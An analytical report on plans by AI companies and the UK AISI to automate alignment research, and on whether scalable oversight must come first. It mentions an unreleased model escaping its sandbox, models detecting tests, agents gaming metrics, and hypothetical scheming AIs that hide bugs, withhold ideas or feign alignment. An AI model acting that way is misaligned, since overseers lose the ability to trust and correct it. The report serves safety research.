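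In January 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers published a list of recommended research directions for the wider field. Under scalable oversight, they asked for training methods that still work when the overseer makes systematic errors that a model could exploit. Bowkis and colleagues later described the same problem in hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. The list also included weak-to-strong generalization and using AI systems to help oversee other AI systems.

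Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision as the problem for its first experiment with automated researchers partly because it hoped a good method would help with research that has no score. For example, it suggests using weak-to-strong supervision to improve Claude's ability to scope research projects. The automated researchers would then help develop the oversight that their successors need.

The second experiment covered only problems that benchmarks can measure. Chen and colleagues considered these comparatively safe to automate because researchers can use a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, to check whether a fix has worked.

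Anthropic warns that agents could eventually produce an "alien science" whose ideas people struggle to verify. It says that using automated researchers requires evaluations the agents can't tamper with and human inspection of both results and methods. It does not explain how people would inspect methods they could no longer understand.

Anthropic already expects people to inspect less in software development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, Claude Code. He places Anthropic at a stage where automatic reviews check the agents' work and people step in only for exceptions. At the next stage, which he says Anthropic is pushing towards, Claude would start most of the agents itself, and people would steer hundreds or thousands of them by stating what they want.

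### Automated auditing

Anthropic relies heavily on automated auditing to measure how aligned its models are. In a tool such as Petri, a person describes a concern, for example that a model might hide its mistakes. An auditor model then creates a situation that could bring out this behaviour. It plays the user, often over many turns, and simulates the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A third model scores the conversation for deception and other problems, and people can then read the worst cases.

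An auditor can invent new situations and follow up on suspicious answers, which a fixed benchmark can't do. But the auditor may share blind spots with the model it tests, and that model may detect that the situation is artificial, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often seems to have done.

Audits have a further limitation for automated alignment research because they examine models, not the research itself. If an agent invents a training method, researchers can audit a model before and after training it with that method. The audits may show that the model now deceives people less often, but not whether the agent's explanation of the improvement is right or whether the method would work on a more capable model.

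Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" in its summary of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and describes benchmarks and auditing tools only as ways to quantify common alignment failures. A better audit score is therefore good evidence that a known failure has become rarer, but much weaker evidence that a model is aligned.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

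OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, then moved its alignment work into the rest of its research organisation. The Alignment Science team is one of the groups now doing this work. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science*, the team studies how to train models to understand what users want, act on it within safety limits, verify what they have done and report their limitations honestly.

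OpenAI's research on "confessions" could help people check AI-written research. A model completes a task and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI rewards the report only for honesty, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. An agent trained this way might admit that it had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. It could not confess to a mistake it had not noticed, such as wrongly concluding that a model had become more honest.

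OpenAI created Superalignment to build an automated alignment researcher, but it now wants a system that advances both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company had met its goal of an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says this system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

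OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small part of their output. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to release a system. They had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

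OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often the agents succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This method is reasonable for tracking progress on coding, but it excludes much of the work that is hard to supervise. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 60 have a clear outcome, and they succeed at 48 of those. The measured success rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on the other 40 tasks.

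### How OpenAI checks its systems

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of AI. Probes examine the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer and an investigative agent look for misbehaviour, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

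OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) adds fixed tests, monitoring during training, simulations of real use and adversarial audits. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has to deal with models that recognise tests. OpenAI has also invested heavily in monitoring models' written reasoning, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this is becoming less effective.

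OpenAI has also changed its requirements for continuing a project. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and investigating misalignment incidents, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

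These checks would help catch an agent that deliberately sabotaged alignment research, but they are less suited to catching one that followed every rule and drew the wrong conclusion. In the hypothetical honesty experiment, for example, the agent does nothing that a monitor would flag as misbehaviour.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI says that people judge the results, but it doesn't explain how they would judge AI-written alignment research that they find hard to evaluate. The reviews might fill this gap if reviewers examined the research behind a safety case in enough detail. As agents do more of that research, reviewers will increasingly need a way to judge the agents' conclusions as well as their conduct.

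### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's alignment team starts from the safety argument a developer would eventually need to make. Its May 2025 research agenda proposes sketching such arguments for promising alignment methods, finding the gaps, and turning each gap into a well-defined problem for specialists. The team chose to start with scalable oversight as a way to train honest AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, co-invented debate while at OpenAI.

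For example, researchers from other fields can work on the gaps in the debate-based safety case by Buhl and colleagues. A complexity theorist doesn't need to be an expert in language models to study when correct answers have stable arguments, and cognitive scientists can study the mistakes human judges make.

To pay for such work, AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services provided computing power. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and was supporting about 60 projects. The grants bring in researchers from outside the AI companies, though some of the money comes from those companies. Outside researchers can't easily test whether a method works at the scale of a company's largest models.

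AISI's researchers have been more explicit than either company about the risks of automating alignment, in the papers by Bowkis and colleagues and by Griffin. They have not yet shown that any oversight method is good enough to oversee an automated researcher.

| Organisation | What AI would do | Main checks | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Propose and test alignment ideas, and eventually do most safety research | Benchmarks, automated audits and human inspection | Two experiments on alignment problems with scores |
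| OpenAI | AI research in general, including alignment | Human judgement of results, monitoring, safety cases and reviews | An automated research intern |
| UK AISI | Does not build an AI researcher | Safety arguments based on oversight, and proposed tests of those arguments | A sketch of a safety case, risk analysis and research grants |

### Do companies use these oversight methods?

Bodkin and colleagues say that no leading AI company is documented as using scalable oversight in production. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as scalable oversight.

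The claim fits what companies have published about full debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. For example, Google DeepMind has trained a Gemini model with a critic on maths problems, but presented this as an experiment. However, companies reveal little about how they train their products, so they could be using one of these methods without saying so.

The claim is harder to defend if scalable oversight includes simpler ways of using AI to supervise AI. Anthropic has long trained Claude partly with constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was beginning to add similar critics to the process in which people rate its models' answers. OpenAI's layered monitoring and Anthropic's automated audits also use AI to review more than people have time to.

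Staff use AI reviewers informally too. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, saying that staff have "really no choice" but to ask one copy of Astra to read another copy's output. This saves people from reading everything, but there is no opposing debater and no reason to expect the second copy to notice errors that both copies make.

None of these uses solves the original proposals' problem of how to get reliable judgements about work that people can't evaluate themselves. Constitutional AI depends on the judging model applying the principles correctly, and a monitor that spots a deleted file may be no help in judging a theory. Companies already use AI-assisted supervision, but they have not documented a method that would let them trust AI-written alignment research on the hardest questions.

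### Will companies use AI labour for alignment?

Even with a reliable method, a company would have to assign enough of its AI labour to alignment, and some critics doubt that it would. AI companies already employ many highly skilled people, most of whom work on making AI more capable. If competition prevents a company from moving its human researchers to alignment now, the company may give the same reason for not moving its AI researchers later.

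One reply is that a company will have more reason to slow down when its systems become dangerous. Critics answer that a company could show today that it is willing to slow down, while it would give up less by doing so. Another reply is that alignment research might keep up with capabilities research without a larger share of the work, because automation would increase the total amount of work on both.

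Suppose a company has 950 researchers working on capabilities and 50 on alignment. Its next model needs 2,000 researcher-years of capabilities work and 200 of alignment work. The capabilities work would take 2.1 years and the alignment work four, so the company would have to hold the finished model back for almost two years. If AI makes both groups ten times as productive, the delay falls to about ten weeks.

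If the company's competitors are also working ten times as fast, a ten-week delay would lose it as much ground as a two-year delay would have before, even though ten weeks sounds much easier to accept. In this example, the company could avoid the delay by moving about 4% of its total workforce from capabilities to alignment, so that both kinds of work finish at about the same time.

Real research may not speed up so evenly. Capabilities research often needs enormous training runs, so a shortage of computing power could limit it more than alignment research. But alignment research may depend more on judgements that AI systems make badly. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear automated AI research because alignment may not keep pace, and OpenAI says it can't assume alignment will.

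There is little public evidence about how companies divide their resources. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power to Superalignment is the clearest commitment to alignment research. In May 2024 the magazine Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI published no accounts of how much the team received, so outsiders had little chance to notice any shortfall.

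eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives a more recent figure of 20% for the extra computation that safety monitoring requires during development. This monitoring may prevent a disaster, but it is not research into how to align the next model.

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 is evidence for both sides. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. A company under commercial pressure can evidently change its priorities after a serious incident.

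On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power affected by new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses", but it does not say how much went to alignment research.

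OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither has proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. They cite a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power companies use for capabilities research and to make them wait before using a new model for AI research. A cap would leave more computing power for alignment, but regulators would have to decide which research counts as capabilities and which as alignment. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both better aligned and more commercially valuable.

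## Must scalable oversight be solved before alignment research is handed to AI?

People who say that scalable oversight has to come first may mean that researchers must solve it before AI does any alignment research, before AI does the parts that nobody can score, or before people let AI make the final judgement about whether a system is safe. Hardly anyone defends the first claim, because AI systems already do alignment research. Most of the disagreement is about the other two.

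### Before AI does any alignment research?

Leike considers the broadest claim in *Alignment is not solved*. Alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and Anthropic had made little progress on such tasks in 2025, so it might seem that automation has to wait. His answer is "Not necessarily", for three reasons:

1. Researchers can already measure progress in much of the field. They can use performance gap recovered (PGR) for scalable oversight, weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model knows without human labels. Automated audits measure how aligned a company's models are, and automated attacks measure how well safeguards contain an untrustworthy model.
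2. People don't have to align superintelligence themselves. They need an AI researcher that is as good as they are and that they can trust. It would be working in their own field, so they could read and understand what it did.
3. If people are able to work out how to align superintelligence, an AI researcher at their level can do it too.

Anthropic's work shows that automating alignment research can at least begin before scalable oversight is solved. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. In an informal poll a few weeks earlier, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If they were right, the tools were raising the output of the remaining staff by at least 11–33%. The agents studied by Chen and colleagues later reduced ten measurable alignment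 failures, also without a solution to scalable oversight.

Even some critics of the plan are automating their research. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving and other researchers from the UK AI Security Institute helped announce Resolution, a non-profit that is investing heavily in automated alignment research.

Leike's argument is weaker where it assumes that the AI researcher is as good as people at everything. A system could match people at coding long before it could tell which experiments matter. Leike points out that researchers spend very little of their time choosing experiments, but a choice that takes an hour can determine what a team does for the next six months.

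### Before AI does the parts that nobody can score?

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that a company can keep judgement calls out of the work it gives to AI. Early in automation, people would still make the most important judgements, deciding whether a result holds outside the experiment, whether agents have gamed a metric, and whether the tests cover enough situations. But the agents would make many smaller choices that affect those decisions. Later, the agents would also invent metrics, propose research directions and write safety assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people.

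A company can't safely find such mistakes by trial and error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if people and agents find no way to align the next model, the company knows this and can hold the model back, but if they find a method that only appears to work, the company has no reason to stop. The agents therefore need to do hard-to-supervise work reliably the first time.

This does not quite make scalable oversight a prerequisite, because Bowkis and colleagues would also accept training on easier tasks if researchers could predict that the skill would carry over. They require some good reason to trust the agents' judgement, and scalable oversight is one of two ways to get it.

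Jacob Pfau, in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, a page of his online comments, reproduces a challenge that he put to Leike under the January post. Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, agreed that AI would soon do much to speed up alignment research. He and Leike discussed three problems:

- **Correlated errors.** Pfau warned that research by one model would lack the independent groups that correct one another's mistakes in human science. Leike agreed that this was a worry. He expects people to go on evaluating the important results while AI does more of the work, so that they can change the agents' instructions when they notice a shared error.
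- **Judgement that people can't isolate.** A model writing new research code decides what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. Pfau argued that people can't afford to check every decision of this kind. Leike thought that most of them arguably don't matter much, but he conceded that performance on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points.
- **Taste that people can't follow.** Pfau worried that models' judgement would become less reliable as they moved beyond human abilities. Leike replied that a human-level researcher would not need to go far beyond them, and that developers could collect training data from alignment researchers. He said it was unclear how to go much further, but left that to the automated researcher. Pfau answered that a model producing many papers' worth of work in a week might develop good instincts that it could not explain. People would then have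 to let those instincts steer the research or accept much slower progress.

Leike's answer to the problem of correlated errors works only for errors that people notice. He is probably right that most small decisions are harmless, but people may not know in advance which ones are. In the hypothetical honesty experiment, for example, one odd sentence accounted for most of the apparent improvement.

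*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well models judge research. AI safety researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. Baig et al. then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals on which the raters were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models did little better than chance.

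The gap may be smaller than it looks, because with so few pairs each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, perhaps because its judgments depended too much on how directly each proposal answered the question.

The human ratings have limits too. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement among researchers at only 53% before the discussions. They raised it partly by leaving out the less certain cases, which may be the ones where a company most needs help. A model could learn to match the experts' confident preferences and still be unreliable on the cases left out.

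In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) similarly expects AI to take over technical work rapidly, while people continue to choose research directions and turn vague concerns into precise questions. In March 2026 he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

### Starting with experiments

Carlsmith would automate experimental research before conceptual research, partly because expert-level AI experimenters could test far more oversight methods than people can, and suggest new ones. He gives several examples of tests they could run:

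- Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then use the model and an oversight method to try to reproduce the results.
- Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether an oversight method helps.
- Agents could forecast what will happen in a simple simulated society. Researchers would run the simulation to find out which forecasts were right.

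People might be able to build an AI that can do conceptual alignment research without first doing a lot of that research themselves, even though the plan can seem circular because it uses AI alignment research to build an AI alignment researcher. Carlsmith compares it to building an AI physicist, which would not necessarily require much new physics.

He is only cautiously optimistic about this. Someone would still have to combine the evidence that the new AI researcher was safe, which is partly a conceptual task. If people needed a lot of AI help with it, the help would have to come from a different system.

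Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies here too, because experiments on oversight involve judgement calls. But a bad oversight method will often fail on questions with known answers, so researchers can catch some mistakes before relying on it. They can be less sure that a method which works on string theory will also work on a safety assessment.

Scheming would make the plan much harder. As Carlsmith points out, a code review that catches an employee's honest mistakes may miss bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. A scheming AI could also withhold its best ideas, and checking the work it did produce would not reveal that it had done so.

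Resolution hopes to catch more errors by using theory as well as experiments. This works best if the two kinds of check fail for different reasons, but a mistaken definition of honesty could make both fail. Resolution's founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming.

### When AI invents the methods for checking AI

Anthropic hopes to train agents to judge fuzzier research, using weak-to-strong methods that its agents invent. This is harmless if people can test the methods on something the AI didn't supply. Doctors can safely prescribe an AI-designed drug if a sound clinical trial shows that it works. Similarly, people can trust an AI-designed oversight method for a certain kind of work if it helps them find errors that someone else planted in that work.

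The circularity becomes a problem when the only evidence for the method comes from the AI that designed it, or from a closely related one. It can also be a problem when the test leaves out the AI's typical mistakes. Suppose a method catches 90% of the errors people usually make and 20% of a kind that only AI agents make. If researchers test it only on human errors, they will expect it to miss 10 errors in every 100. But if half of the errors in AI-written research are the kind only AI agents make, it will miss 45 in every 100, even if nobody is scheming.

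Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, helps explain why the problem may get worse. Hubinger thought that people could still understand what models did by reviewing it directly, and that they sometimes needed AI help only because the transcripts were long. Once a system acts in ways too complex for people to follow, people will no longer have reliable answers to test a method against.

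He suggests creating models with known faults so that researchers know what they should find, although natural faults might look different. Researchers could also use interpretability to look for misalignment inside a model. Hubinger sees no fundamental reason why this should become harder as models improve, but he expects judging models by their behaviour to become harder.

### Before people give up the final judgement?

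Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP (a trustworthy, expert-level AI researcher) from a "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research sound and safe. He suggests that people could keep reviewing an alignment MVP's work without slowing it down if they stepped in only when they found a problem.

One reader found Carlsmith's account confusing. The reader argued that if the system still needs people, the research isn't fully automated, and a company can't quickly turn computing power into more of it. If the system doesn't need people, the company has already handed the research over to AI. Carlsmith had also described an AI that can do everything experts do, but elsewhere suggested that the AI could stick to limited, short-term tasks. The reader pointed out that experts also have to make sure the pieces form a workable plan, and worried about an unintentional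 "shell game" over which work has to come before the alignment MVP.

Carlsmith replied that his analysis would change little if readers assumed the system was ready for a hand-off and able to pursue long-term plans. He also said that judging a long-term plan can be a short task, which someone could do in five minutes for a small reward. Assuming the system is ready for a hand-off clarifies the definition but makes the standard harder to meet, because a company would need enough evidence to trust the system to work without people, even if it planned to keep them involved.

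Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) directly challenges the idea that people must solve scalable oversight before handing alignment research to AI. Clymer says a company has passed the buck when AI agents do most of its software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. This could happen without a formal decision. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, a person may still approve the work but cannot meaningfully check it.

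Clymer thinks handing safety research to AI agents would improve safety if the agents were more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replaced. A company could test capability by removing the AI safety research of 2024 from a model's training data and checking whether agents rediscover it. Trustworthiness would be harder to establish, because the company would need to know that the agents would behave as well in use as they did in tests. Clymer does not think people need to spend much time on oversight methods for superintelligence, since AI systems could develop them later.

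Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked how people who can't recognise good alignment arguments could train an AI whose arguments they should trust. He imagined a foundation that wrongly believes powerful AI is far away. It holds essay contests to find its own mistakes, but the judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay. Training an AI on those judgements would do little to reward it for pointing out the foundation's mistake.

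Clymer answered that an AI could learn how people improve their views over time, instead of just copying their current views. In his example, an AI learns to simulate three months of a researcher's work. Copies of it then build and check a version that can simulate six months, and so on. Each step is small, so he thinks a serious failure is unlikely unless the new system is only pretending to be aligned. Another reader objected that some work can't be divided among copies, and said that a similar experiment had failed earlier. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably far from the best.

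A further objection was that a company might not know what to do if it found signs of pretence. Training against those signs may only teach the model to hide them. Clymer suggested training against one detection tool and using another to check whether the behaviour had gone, though he accepted that this would be tricky. His approach leaves people with less research to check, but it requires them to be much more confident that the AI doing the research can be trusted.

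Hubinger calls using AI to work on the hard parts of alignment "a very good plan", but gives four reasons why people should work on them too:

- Automation is gradual, so alignment research may still need a lot of human work when the hardest problems arrive.
- People may have to solve some of those problems to align the AI researcher itself.
- People who have not worked on a problem won't know what they need the AI researcher to do, and can't give it useful feedback.
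- In a race, a company may not have time to leave everything until the end.

### What evidence would justify each further step?

A company could delegate one kind of decision at a time and require stronger evidence for each:

| What AI would take over | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Improving a score that people chose | The gains hold on hidden tests and new models, and people have inspected the methods for cheating |
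| Choosing and interpreting experiments | Agents match experts on finished research that they have not seen, and reviewers find most of the errors planted in AI-written work |
| Writing the overall safety assessment | People using an oversight method find shared errors that an outside team has hidden across many studies |
| Making the final judgement | The agents have proved more reliable than people where the two disagreed, and tools that nobody used in training find no sign of pretence |

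The two Anthropic experiments provide some of this evidence for improving a score, though the agents' methods did not always work on new tasks and models. The evidence so far for choosing and interpreting experiments is mostly discouraging. Fable 5 agreed with experts less often than other researchers did, and the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues abandoned promising ideas after weak experiments. Nobody has published a test of an oversight method on a whole body of alignment research.

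A record of good decisions would have to be long. If people can recognise serious errors and find none in 300 randomly chosen decisions by an agent, they can be about 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below 1%. At a rate just under 1%, the agent would still make nearly 100 serious errors in its next 10,000 similar decisions.

For the final judgement, a company would therefore need cases where it could learn the truth in some other way. For example, it could ask agents and people to predict how a model would behave in a new setting, then see who was right. A reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that alignment research could ever rely on outside evidence as much as capabilities research does, because companies can measure capabilities by revenue but have to judge alignment for themselves. Clymer's test of rediscovering past research would also provide outside evidence, but only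 about questions that people have already answered.
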